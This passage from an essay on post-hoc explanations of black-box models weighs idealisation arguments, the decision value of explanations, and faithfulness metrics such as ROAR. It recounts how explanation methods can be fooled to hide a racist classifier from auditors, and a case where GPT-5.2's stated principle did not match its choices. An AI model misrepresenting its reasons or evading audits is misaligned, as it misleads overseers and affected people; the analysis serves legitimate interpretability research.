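2. The second model does not always give the same outputs as the black box.
3. A model that differs from the black box in both of these ways probably gives no significant understanding of it.
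4. Therefore, such methods do not give a significant degree of understanding.

Like Rudin, Fleisher accepts that the second model computes a different function and sometimes gives different outputs. But he denies that these differences prevent understanding, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Idealised scientific models also work differently from the things they describe, and they also make some wrong predictions.
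2. They still give scientists significant understanding, partly because leaving out or distorting minor causes can reveal the main pattern.
3. LIME's linear models distort black boxes in a similar way.
4. Therefore, they can also give significant understanding.

### The ideal gas law

Fleisher's main example of an idealisation is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The theory behind the law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. Real molecules do take up space and attract one another, but a student who learns the law still learns something true about gases, such as that halving a gas's volume roughly doubles its pressure.

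The van der Waals equation corrects for the size and attraction of the molecules, so it shows how much the idealisation matters. For one mole (44 grams) of carbon dioxide at 27 °C, the two equations give these pressures:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar |
| 0.25 litres | 100 bar | 62 bar |

In the large container the molecules are far apart and hardly affect one another, so the ideal gas law is wrong by only 0.4%, but in the small container its answer is about 60% too high. Chemists know this in advance, so they use the law at low pressures and a more accurate equation at high ones.

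### Whether LIME idealises in the same way

Fleisher gives three signs that a false element in a model is an idealisation rather than a mistake. One is that it makes the model simple enough to understand. LIME's short linear formulas are simple enough, but so are many useless models, and Fleisher accepts that simplicity alone is weak evidence.

Another sign is *flagging*, where scientists give a quantity an obviously false value to show that it makes no important difference. The ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and competent readers know that the attraction exists but is negligible. Fleisher argues that LIME does the same when it greys out most of a photograph, since the network processed those pixels but they had little effect on the label.

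The third sign is that the falsehood leaves out causes that do matter, so people can see a pattern they care about. Vampire bats feed blood to other bats that have failed to find any. Biologists use a model to explain how this habit could have evolved, in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect real bats, but including them would make it harder to see the long-term benefit of returning favours. LIME similarly gives less weight to large changes to the input. Fleisher thinks this suits a loan applicant, who is more likely to manage a small rise in income than a complete change in her finances.

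The comparison with the ideal gas law is weakest when a zero is meant to flag a factor as negligible. Physicists have evidence from outside the law that attraction between gas molecules is negligible at low pressure. A LIME user often has only the zero weight as evidence that a feature is negligible, and the earlier examples showed that LIME can give an important feature a weight at or near zero.

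Fleisher could reply that LIME finds its weights by a kind of experiment, since it switches off parts of the input and runs the black box on each altered version. This is a good answer to the objection that post-hoc reasons have no causal connection to the output. But the result depends on the kernel width and on what replaces the missing parts, and users rarely choose or see either.

The defence also doesn't extend automatically to other methods. Fleisher values LIME for showing how small changes would affect the result, but SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing when Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on that question.

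Páez's later paper gives another reason to doubt the comparison. He argues that simple surrogates of a whole model fit neither of the two standard kinds of idealisation. *Galilean* idealisations are temporary simplifications that scientists hope to remove as their mathematics and computers improve, but removing every simplification from a surrogate would give back the black box. *Aristotelian* idealisations keep only the causes that made a difference. Many surrogates can match the same black box equally well while using different features, so they can't all have isolated those causes. Páez concludes that people should judge a surrogate by what it allows particular users to do. However, running the black box on unusual combinations of features could often show which of two surrogates uses the right features.

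### How much faithfulness the defence still requires

When Fleisher calls an explanation imperfectly faithful, he means that it lacks output fidelity: the surrogate's outputs sometimes differ from the black box's. The surrogate "refuse tenants" matches the black box on all the lender's records, but it names the wrong cause. On Fleisher's account, an explanation gives understanding by conveying *causal patterns*, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another. "Refuse tenants" therefore gives no understanding of the refusals, because turning a tenant into a homeowner would not change the lender's decision.

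Under Fleisher's argument, an unfaithful explanation can be wrong about minor causes and about how the model combines its inputs, but it must get the main causes right. He is stricter about the reasons a lender owes a refused applicant. If the lender tells her that her income was too low, her income must have driven the decision.

This argument counters the claim that a simpler, less accurate model can never give understanding. It doesn't show whether any particular LIME explanation identifies the main causes.

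### Knowing where an explanation fails

Against sceptics, Fleisher argues that people can know whether an explanation is a good idealisation even when nobody understands the black box it describes. He compares their position to that of scientists, who can understand subatomic particles or the climate only through models. Scientists trust a model because it predicts well, explains a lot and fits the evidence, and he thinks people should judge post-hoc explanations by the same standards.

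Fleisher admits that many current explanations would fail. LIME and SHAP often give conflicting explanations, and people can deliberately manipulate some methods. He allows that successful uses may be rare now, and claims only that there is no reason in principle to give up. His reply therefore leaves much of the ersatz-understanding objection unanswered, because Babic and colleagues were warning about the methods doctors have now.

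Testing an explanation of a black box should be easier than testing a theory of particles, since anyone with access to the black box can run it on new inputs. Users often don't do this, however. Fleisher writes that LIME warns its user when it can't produce a reasonably faithful model. But *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) argues that LIME does not measure the accuracy of its coefficients, and reports large errors in its regressions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how well the linear model fits, but a loan officer who sees only a bar chart of weights gets no warning when the fit is poor.

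Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that post-hoc explanations can give scientific understanding if people know where and how an explanation diverges from the truth. Oh calls this knowledge "awareness of departure" and the resulting standard *bounded factivity*, because the explanation has to be true only within stated limits.

The ideal gas law meets this condition well, since a chemist can check a pressure gauge to know whether to trust the law. LIME users have no equivalent check. A loan officer may know that all LIME explanations are approximations, but she can't tell from that whether the one in front of her is badly wrong. Oh concedes that nobody has yet turned the condition into measurable criteria or said what limits would be strict enough.

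She could check the explanation by changing the applicant's debt and rerunning the lender's model. But she would then learn the effect of the debt from the model itself, so LIME would mainly have helped her choose what to test.

### The comparison with human experts

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to Babic and colleagues in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They claim that even when post-hoc explanations don't reproduce the model's reasoning, they can improve doctors' functional understanding, make doctors more accurate when they work with a model, and help them justify their decisions.

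Their evidence for functional understanding is an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. They argue that a doctor who can do this has some causal understanding of the model and can better judge how much weight to give its advice. They quote Páez in support, although he considers functional understanding too limited to be the goal. The experiment is still evidence against the claim that all such understanding is false, because people who only felt that they understood would not have predicted better.

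For accuracy, they cite a study in which radiologists did better with heat maps. The study is better evidence that the maps are useful than that they give understanding, since people can make better decisions without learning how a model works, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed.

They suggest that doctors justify a decision by combining an explanation with information about how the developers designed and tested the system. They point out that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. Suppose a manager rejects a proposal because it threatens his own role, but says that there is no money for it. If there really is no money, he has given a good reason to reject it. But he would still reject it if money became available, so his stated reason is a poor guide to what he will do. Similarly, an unfaithful explanation may give a doctor sound medical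 grounds for a diagnosis without showing her when the model would change its answer.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. Human experts often can't report how they reached a judgement, and their explanations can be biased or encourage overconfidence, yet hospitals rely on them every day.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an unfaithful explanation is always worthless. It is a weaker defence of the explanations themselves, because hospitals trust doctors largely for their training and results, not for the faithfulness of their explanations. The comparison therefore supports trusting a well-tested black box at least as much as it supports adding explanations to it.

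Oh draws the same parallel but notes that researchers can examine and test the inside of a network far more systematically than a human mind. Oh counts this as an advantage of post-hoc explanations. It also means developers have less excuse than doctors for giving an explanation that nobody has checked.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can make doctors rely too much on a model, and they suggest remedies such as having doctors make their own judgement before seeing its advice. They say explanations are not a "silver bullet", and that hospitals also need to train doctors and monitor the systems after introducing them.

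### From understanding a model to understanding the world

Scientists often care less about a model than about what it was trained to predict. Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Explanations of a neural network drew the researchers' attention to fat cells near the *islets*, the clusters of cells that release insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances directly and found that the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

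The finding rests on these measurements. An explanation that misdescribed the network could have suggested the same hypothesis, and the measurements would have confirmed it just as well. The study is therefore good evidence that an unfaithful post-hoc explanation can be useful in research, as Babic and colleagues also accept, but it doesn't show that the researchers understood the network.

In a later paper, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model need not reveal how the world works. Scientists test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test compares how the model reaches its predictions with how the world produces the outcomes.

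One of their examples concerns networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps were faithful, but they highlighted markers in the same way as lung tissue, so telling the two apart took knowledge of medicine and of where the images came from.

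Testing at more hospitals exposed this fault, but would not expose every fault of this kind. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A network that detects the position will then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, however many ordinary X-rays researchers collect. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to alter the images or find a hospital that positions every patient the same way.

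The problem remains even if a model is never wrong. A natural process might add two quantities, subtract one from the other, and multiply the results, giving (x + y)(x − y). A model that computes x² − y² will predict the result perfectly. A faithful explanation of the model will describe two squares and a subtraction, although the process never squares anything.

Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that scientists need other evidence to establish them. This does not refute Fleisher, whose claim is about people's understanding of the black box itself. The same limit applies equally to a rule list that shows its computation exactly, so it is not a special problem for post-hoc methods.

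It does weaken one argument for putting faithfulness first in scientific research. If even a perfectly faithful explanation yields only a hypothesis, scientists may reasonably use a less faithful one that suggests better hypotheses, as Chen and colleagues' conditional scores did for genes. But they should be careful about citing the model's accuracy as support for those hypotheses. A model's accurate predictions are some evidence that the features it uses are worth investigating, but an unfaithful explanation may point to features the model never used.

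## The view that an explanation should be judged by the decisions it improves

A scientist who uses an unfaithful explanation because it suggests good hypotheses is judging it by its results. Some researchers would judge all explanations, including those that doctors, lenders and engineers use, in this way. In their view, faithfulness matters only if it helps someone do something better, and it may help in some uses but not in others.

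### Naming a task, a user and a payoff

In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should say which task it helps with and how people would use it. Many researchers instead prove that a method is faithful or ask people whether they find it intuitive. If a later experiment finds no benefit, it is hard to tell whether the explanation was bad or the task was one where no explanation could help much.

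Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use statistical decision theory to define the requirement precisely. A decision task consists of the actions a user can take, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state before the user sees any evidence.

In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it has a fixed payoff in between. If that fixed payoff is 0.5, the doctor should order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%. If it is 0.2, the threshold falls to 20%. Suppose an explanation correctly raises the doctor's estimate from 10% to 30%. This changes the decision only when the payoff for skipping is 0.2, so whether the explanation is valuable depends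 on that payoff.

The payoff would be different for other users. For a developer repairing a model, it could be the repaired model's accuracy on new data. For an auditor looking for a fault in the training data, it could be 1 for naming the right fault and 0 otherwise.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by how closely they resemble real use.

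| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people doing a simplified task | People predict the model's output from the input and the explanation |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Researchers count the rules in a rule list |

The example in the middle row is called *forward simulation*. In the related *counterfactual simulation*, people say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. In a simpler human-grounded test, people pick the better of two explanations, but this mostly measures plausibility. Forward simulation is better evidence because it has a correct answer. However, someone can predict every output of a model without knowing which outputs are wrong, which is mainly what a doctor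 needs to know.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend that researchers match the test to the claim. If they claim that a method helps doctors, they should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. If they claim only that it produces shorter rule lists, counting the rules is enough, provided that earlier experiments have shown that people follow shorter lists more easily.

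One proposal for finding out which cheap tests can replace expensive ones is to record how well many methods work on many real tasks, then look for tasks with similar needs. Preventing medical errors at the bedside may resemble moderating abusive posts, because both require a quick decision about a single case. A scientist exploring a large dataset has hours to study an explanation and may need a different kind.

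Most measures of faithfulness are functionally-grounded under this classification, because they involve no people. A high faithfulness score is therefore a reason to expect better decisions only if someone has shown that the two are correlated on that kind of task.

### What an explanation is worth

This example, adapted from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), shows how to put a value on information. Suppose that getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 100, that carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, and that it rains on 20% of days. If you know nothing else, your best choice is to leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 20 a day. Suppose also that a quarter of days are cloudy, that it rains on 80% of those, and that it never rains on the others. If you look at the sky and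 take the umbrella only when it is cloudy, your average loss falls to 2.5, so looking is worth 17.5 a day. A weather app that reports only whether it is cloudy is worth the same 17.5 to someone in a windowless office, but nothing to someone who has already looked at the sky.

The value of an explanation is defined in the same way:

value = R(what the user has, plus the explanation) − R(what the user has)

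R is the expected payoff of an ideal user, who knows how often each piece of evidence occurs with each state of the world and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Real people may gain less from the explanation, or do worse with it than without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman call the average gain of real people the *behavioural value* and would measure it in a randomised experiment.

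An explanation can help an actual user much less than it would help an ideal one. In one of their tests, the task was to judge whether a language model's developers had trained it on toxic comments. Descriptions of the three most important patterns inside the model contained almost all the available information, and further patterns added nothing for the ideal user. But another language model, acting as the auditor, gained only 2 percentage points of accuracy from three descriptions and 4 from five.

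Guo, Wu and colleagues estimate what people already know from their unaided decisions, since any information people use should affect what they decide. They then measure how much an ideal user would gain from new information on top of those decisions. They used this to design a version of SHAP that highlights the features behind what a model's prediction adds to a person's own judgement. In their experiment, people who saw this version alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than people who saw only ordinary SHAP.

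### Payoffs that leave something out

Judging an explanation by the decisions it improves works only as well as the payoff used to score those decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations precisely when they can't fully state what they want. A hospital might use a system that chooses treatments to lower cholesterol, and notice only later that the system doesn't account for whether patients will keep taking the pills. A payoff the hospital wrote down in advance would probably have left this out too.

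A reader of Hullman's post raised a similar objection with the example of a loan officer. The explanation for a refusal is that the applicant has less job security because she is trans. The officer may grant the loan even if this increases the expected number of defaults. If the payoff counts only defaults, the explanation made the decision worse, but the officer may be right to think it made the decision better.

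Hullman accepts that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the payoff is wrong. Guo, Ustun and Hullman partly address this by calculating the value for a family of payoffs and reporting the lowest. This helps when doctors disagree about how much worse it is to miss a disease than to order an unnecessary biopsy, but not when the payoffs omit something nobody has thought of.

The loan officer's case also shows that adding such values to the payoff can make faithfulness more important. If the model never used anything related to the applicant being trans, the officer was trying to correct an injustice that did not occur.

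### When the user already sees the input and the output

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the model's output cannot improve the decisions of an ideal user who already has both. An ideal doctor, for example, knows exactly how every possible X-ray relates to the disease. A heat map computed from the X-ray and the model's diagnosis can only rearrange or discard information that she has already used. If she has all of the model's input, the diagnosis also gives her no new information.

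Such an explanation can therefore help only because real users fall short of the ideal, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several ways they do. A doctor may not be able to extract everything from an X-ray, so a heat map may draw her attention to something she missed. Or she may have sound knowledge but too little time to apply it to every case. As a shortcut, she can check whether the highlighted regions are the ones she would expect to matter, and accept the diagnosis if they are.

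This shortcut uses plausibility as evidence that the model is right. It works only if sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers more often than wrong ones. It also doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the subject, because she can't tell which highlights are sensible. She would need something more direct, such as the probability that the model's answer is correct.

The theorem does not cover explanations that draw on anything besides the input and output. For example, a refused loan applicant knows her application and the result, but not the lender's model. From an explanation that draws on the model, she could learn something that she would not learn even by reasoning perfectly about her own case.

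Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much an explanation adds for an observer who has already seen a question and a model's answer. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had the models explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

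(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests the original explanations contained information about the model that an observer could not get from the question and answer alone.

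### How a false explanation can carry information

An explanation that is false in every detail can still show whether an answer is right. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a heat map that signals this perfectly by marking random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong.

A more realistic signal would be noisy. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. The heat map marks content words for 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and punctuation for the rest.

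| Highlighted | Model right | Model wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| Punctuation | 80 | 140 | 36% |

A user who sees content words should therefore have 92% trust in the answer, and a user who sees punctuation should have 36%. This is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence. For content words it gives

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72/0.78 ≈ 0.92

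Suppose the user can answer 70% of the questions correctly without help, and that this rate is the same whatever the model answers or the heat map marks. Without the heat map, she does best by accepting every answer from the model, which gives her a score of 80%. With the heat map, she accepts the 780 answers for which it marks content words and answers the other 220 questions herself. She gets 720 of the first group and 0.7 × 220 = 154 of the second group right, a total of 874, or 87.4%. The heat map raises her score by 7.4 percentage points, although everything it marks is irrelevant to the model's answer.

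Her gain depends on how often she is right when she overrides the model. If the questions the model gets wrong are also hard for her, and she answers only half of the punctuation cases correctly, her score falls to 83%. She gains as long as she gets more than 36% of those cases right.

A faithful heat map might be less useful on this task. If the model relies on content words for nearly all its answers, right or wrong, the map will mark content words almost every time and give the user little help in deciding when to trust the model.

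However, the user of the false heat map relies on a link that may not last. For example, after the developers update the system, content words could appear in 90% of wrong cases as well.

| Highlighted | Model right | Model wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| Punctuation | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The highlights no longer indicate whether an answer is right. A user who follows the same policy gets 720 + 0.7 × 100 = 790 right, or 79%, which is slightly worse than accepting every answer. Her policy stops being better than accepting every answer once content words appear in more than about 83% of wrong cases. She is also too confident in most of the answers she accepts, because she still thinks that highlighted content words mean a 92% chance of a right answer. She can't see this change on her screen, and would have to check the model's answers against the correct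 ones again to discover it.

### The same effect in real explanations

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021), Ye and Durrett used LIME to score the words that a question-answering model relied on, then added up the scores by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. They trained a second model on 500 examples to predict whether the first model's answer was right, using these totals and simpler clues.

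In the hardest test, each passage ended with an added sentence containing a tempting wrong answer. The second model judged 63.6% of answers correctly without the LIME scores and 70.3% with them. On two more ordinary sets of questions, the scores raised that figure by only about 1 percentage point. The scores can help even if they are unfaithful, because if LIME misdescribes the first model in a consistent way, the second model can learn from that pattern too.

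The link also failed to hold in the way the invented example suggests. When Ye and Durrett trained the second model on the passages with tempting sentences and used it on the ordinary questions, it ranked answers by reliability less well than the first model's own confidence did. The second model's training did carry over between the two ordinary sets.

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) examined explanations that language models write for their own answers. In one test, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, read short passages about invented people and answered questions such as "Who hangs out with a student?" It gave each answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The model answered correctly 55% of the time.

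Ye and Durrett recorded whether each explanation agreed with the passage and whether it supported the answer. Their percentages imply that the answer was right in 93% of cases where the explanation agreed with the passage and 14% of cases where it did not. When the explanation supported the answer, as it did 95% of the time, the answer was right in 56% of cases. Readers could therefore have judged the answers far better by checking the explanation against the passage than by checking whether it supported the answer, which would have helped very little.

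### Which uses survive unfaithfulness

An unfaithful explanation can still help people spot errors, as the heat map shows, and predict a model's outputs on familiar inputs. In the earlier lending example, the surrogate "refuse tenants" matched every decision on record, although the lender was refusing people who had lived at their address for only a short time. How much this difference matters depends on what someone does with the surrogate.

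| Use | What someone does with "refuse tenants" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a familiar case | A broker checks whether a client like those in the records rents | The prediction is right |
| Predict the effect of a change | An applicant buys a house and moves in | The lender refuses her, because her stay at the new address is too short |
| Contest a decision | An applicant proves that the lender wrongly recorded her as a tenant | The refusal stands |
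| Repair the model | A developer deletes tenancy from the data | The model's decisions stay the same |

The broker only needs tenancy and refusal to occur together. The other three act on tenancy and expect the decision to change, so they need tenancy to be a cause of the decision. Measuring how well the rule "refuse tenants" predicts past decisions can't show whether the rule will help those three.

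Mayne and colleagues' score mostly measures usefulness for prediction, although they call it a measure of faithfulness. They took the similar cases from real datasets, so features that usually occur together in the data also tend to occur together in the test. If someone applied their test to the lender's records, "refuse tenants" would make every prediction correct and get a perfect score.

### Which uses need faithfulness

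An explanation that predicts well on average can still mislead someone who relies on it to predict the effect of a particular change. In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would carry on again.

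A faithful explanation may not improve a decision if it answers the wrong question. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP can accurately divide a model's output among the features and still do little better than guessing at how the output would respond to a change. They agree with Hullman that researchers should define the task first.

The punctuation heat map helps a developer find wrong answers, but it doesn't show what caused them, which she needs to know to repair the model. If she took the highlights literally, she might waste a week changing how the model handles commas.

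Pinto and Paquette argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) that a useful explanation must be at least minimally faithful and understandable. The punctuation heat map is a counterexample if they mean every use. But they write about education, where a teacher may want to know why a model has classed a student as disengaged so that she can help. If the model relied on long pauses but the explanation points to wrong answers, she will probably offer the wrong kind of help. Their requirement seems right for a teacher who acts on the stated reason.

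Contesting a decision is different because the person who provides the explanation may not want it to help. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how someone could hide a racist classifier from both methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. A dishonest developer can add a component that detects these inputs and applies a harmless rule to them. LIME and SHAP then describe that rule, while real people still get the racist decisions.

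According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), post-hoc methods leave so many choices open that a company whose interests conflict with the recipient's can manipulate the explanation to its own advantage. For example, a lender could, without deliberate fraud, try several baselines for SHAP and send the applicant whichever result is least likely to cause a complaint.

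Such an explanation might rate very well if judged by the lender's payoff, since fewer complaints save money. But it could harm the applicant, because it may persuade her to drop a case she would have won. Judging explanations by the decisions they improve therefore doesn't settle whose decisions should count, and here the lender and the applicant want opposite things from the letter.

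## Whether faithfulness can be measured

A measure of faithfulness could help a lender and an applicant agree on whether an explanation is faithful, even if they want opposite things from it. It would also help anyone whose explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. But nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to check an explanation against, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They assume that an observable change, such as a fall in the model's score when they delete a word, shows what the model relied on.

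### Three assumptions beneath the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg grouped existing faithfulness tests by their underlying assumptions, of which they found three. Each assumption can fail, and they leave it to others to judge whether it holds.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Researchers rely on it when they treat a surrogate's output fidelity as evidence of faithfulness, or when they reject a method for giving different explanations of two models that make identical decisions. The formulas (x + y)(x − y) and x² − y² from the earlier example are a counterexample, because they always give the same result by different steps.

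The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, a small change to the input that doesn't change the output should barely change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure of this called *max-sensitivity*, which is the largest possible change in an explanation's scores when the input changes by no more than a chosen distance.

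Suppose a lender refuses anyone who owes more than $10,000 or has lived at their address for less than two years. One applicant owes $10,100 and moved in 25 months ago. Another owes $9,900 and moved in 23 months ago. The lender refuses the first because of debt and the second because of time at their address, so a faithful explanation has to change abruptly between two nearly identical applicants. A method that gave every applicant the same explanation would have a perfect max-sensitivity of zero.

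The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. Researchers must assume this when they test a heat map by deleting the words it marks. The assumption fails whenever features interact, as in the earlier models "a AND b" and "a OR b".

### Scores based on altered inputs

Most faithfulness metrics alter the input and record how the model responds. Let s(x) be the score, usually a probability, that the model gives to the class it predicted for the input x. Let R be the set of features that the explanation names. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the formulas for several metrics, including these two:

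comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model's score should fall when it loses the features that mattered. Sufficiency should be low, despite the name, because those features alone should keep the score up.

Both formulas need a set of features, so if an explanation gives every word a number, the researcher must decide how many of the top words to include. Many researchers average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the predicted class changes instead of how far the score falls. It also removes the same number of words for every type of explanation, because it would otherwise delete more text for explanations that mark whole phrases than for those that mark single words.

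*Deletion and insertion curves* avoid choosing a cut-off by using the whole ranking. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes features one by one, starting with the most important, and plots the score. For an insertion curve, the researcher starts from an empty or blurred input and restores features in the same order. The area under each curve is roughly an average over the steps:

deletion area = average of s(x without the top k features)

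insertion area = average of s(the top k features alone)

A good ranking makes the score fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so the area under the deletion curve should be small and the area under the insertion curve large. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a much weaker test. It checks only whether altering the top feature changes the prediction more than altering the bottom one, so an explanation can pass even if all the features in between are in the wrong order.

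*Infidelity* tests the numbers themselves. If φ is the list of scores and I is a change that the researcher subtracts from the input, then

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I is the fall in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better, but the result depends on which changes the researcher averages over. For "a AND b" at (1, 1), SHAP gives each feature a score of 1/2. Switching off either feature or both lowers the output by 1. If the researcher switches off one feature at a time, SHAP's scores have an infidelity of 1/4, while scores of 1 and 1 have an infidelity of 0. If the researcher only switches off both together, SHAP's scores have an infidelity of 0, while scores of 1 and 1 have an infidelity of 1.

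### Three words and two verdicts

Even simple metrics can disagree about a very short text. Suppose a model rates how positive the film review "decent, not boring" is, and gives these scores to the full review and to parts of it:

| Words the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| decent, not, boring | 1 |
| decent | 0.5 |
| decent, boring | 0.5 |
| not | 0.1 |
| not, boring | 0.9 |

One explanation says that the model relied on "decent", and another says that it relied on "not".

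| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "decent" | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| "not" | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

"Decent" ranks highest on sufficiency because it preserves half the score by itself. "Not" does almost nothing alone, but it ranks highest on comprehensiveness because "boring" no longer counts in the film's favour when it is removed.

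Part of the conflict comes from limiting the explanation to one word. The pair "not boring" has a sufficiency of 0.1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.5, so it does at least as well as either single word on both metrics. But the underlying cause is that the words interact, whereas the linearity assumption requires them to contribute independently. Naming only *a* gives the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency for "a AND b", and the reverse for "a OR b".

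### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting part of an input may lower the model's score even if the model didn't need the deleted information. A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail on it for that reason alone.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. An image network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks that they trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

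They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and ranked them in exactly the wrong order. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

Their remedy is *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. The researcher removes the top t% of pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the result, and measures its accuracy. The comparison is with removing the same share at random:

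ROAR advantage = accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removal by the explanation

Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than removing pixels at random. Two other methods did far better. Both combine gradients over noisy copies of the image, one by squaring them and the other by taking their variance.

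But ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the explanations, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier model uses x₁ in data where x₂ always equals x₁, so a faithful explanation names x₁. If a researcher removes x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, which gives the faithful explanation the worst possible result. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features in stages and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once all the copies are gone. This can show that copies exist, but not which one the original model used.

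### Attempts to repair remove-and-retrain

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the region an explanation highlights. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the area of bird photographs in two ways, neither of which used any information about the model. Retrained networks were right 71.0% of the time when scattered random pixels were removed, but only 28.2% of the time when one random rectangle was removed, because neighbouring pixels can't make up for a whole missing region. A method that highlights compact blobs therefore has an advantage whether or not the network used them.

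They then blurred the maps from a range of explanation methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the rectangle, because blurring may make a map more accurate by removing noise.

Their formal counterexample does not have this weakness. The data consist of two coin flips, and the correct label is the first. One explanation faithfully names whichever flip the model relies on. If the model relies on the second flip, removing it leaves the first in the data, and a retrained model can still predict the label. Another explanation always names the first flip, regardless of the model. Removing that flip removes all information about the label, so this explanation gets a better ROAR result than the faithful one.

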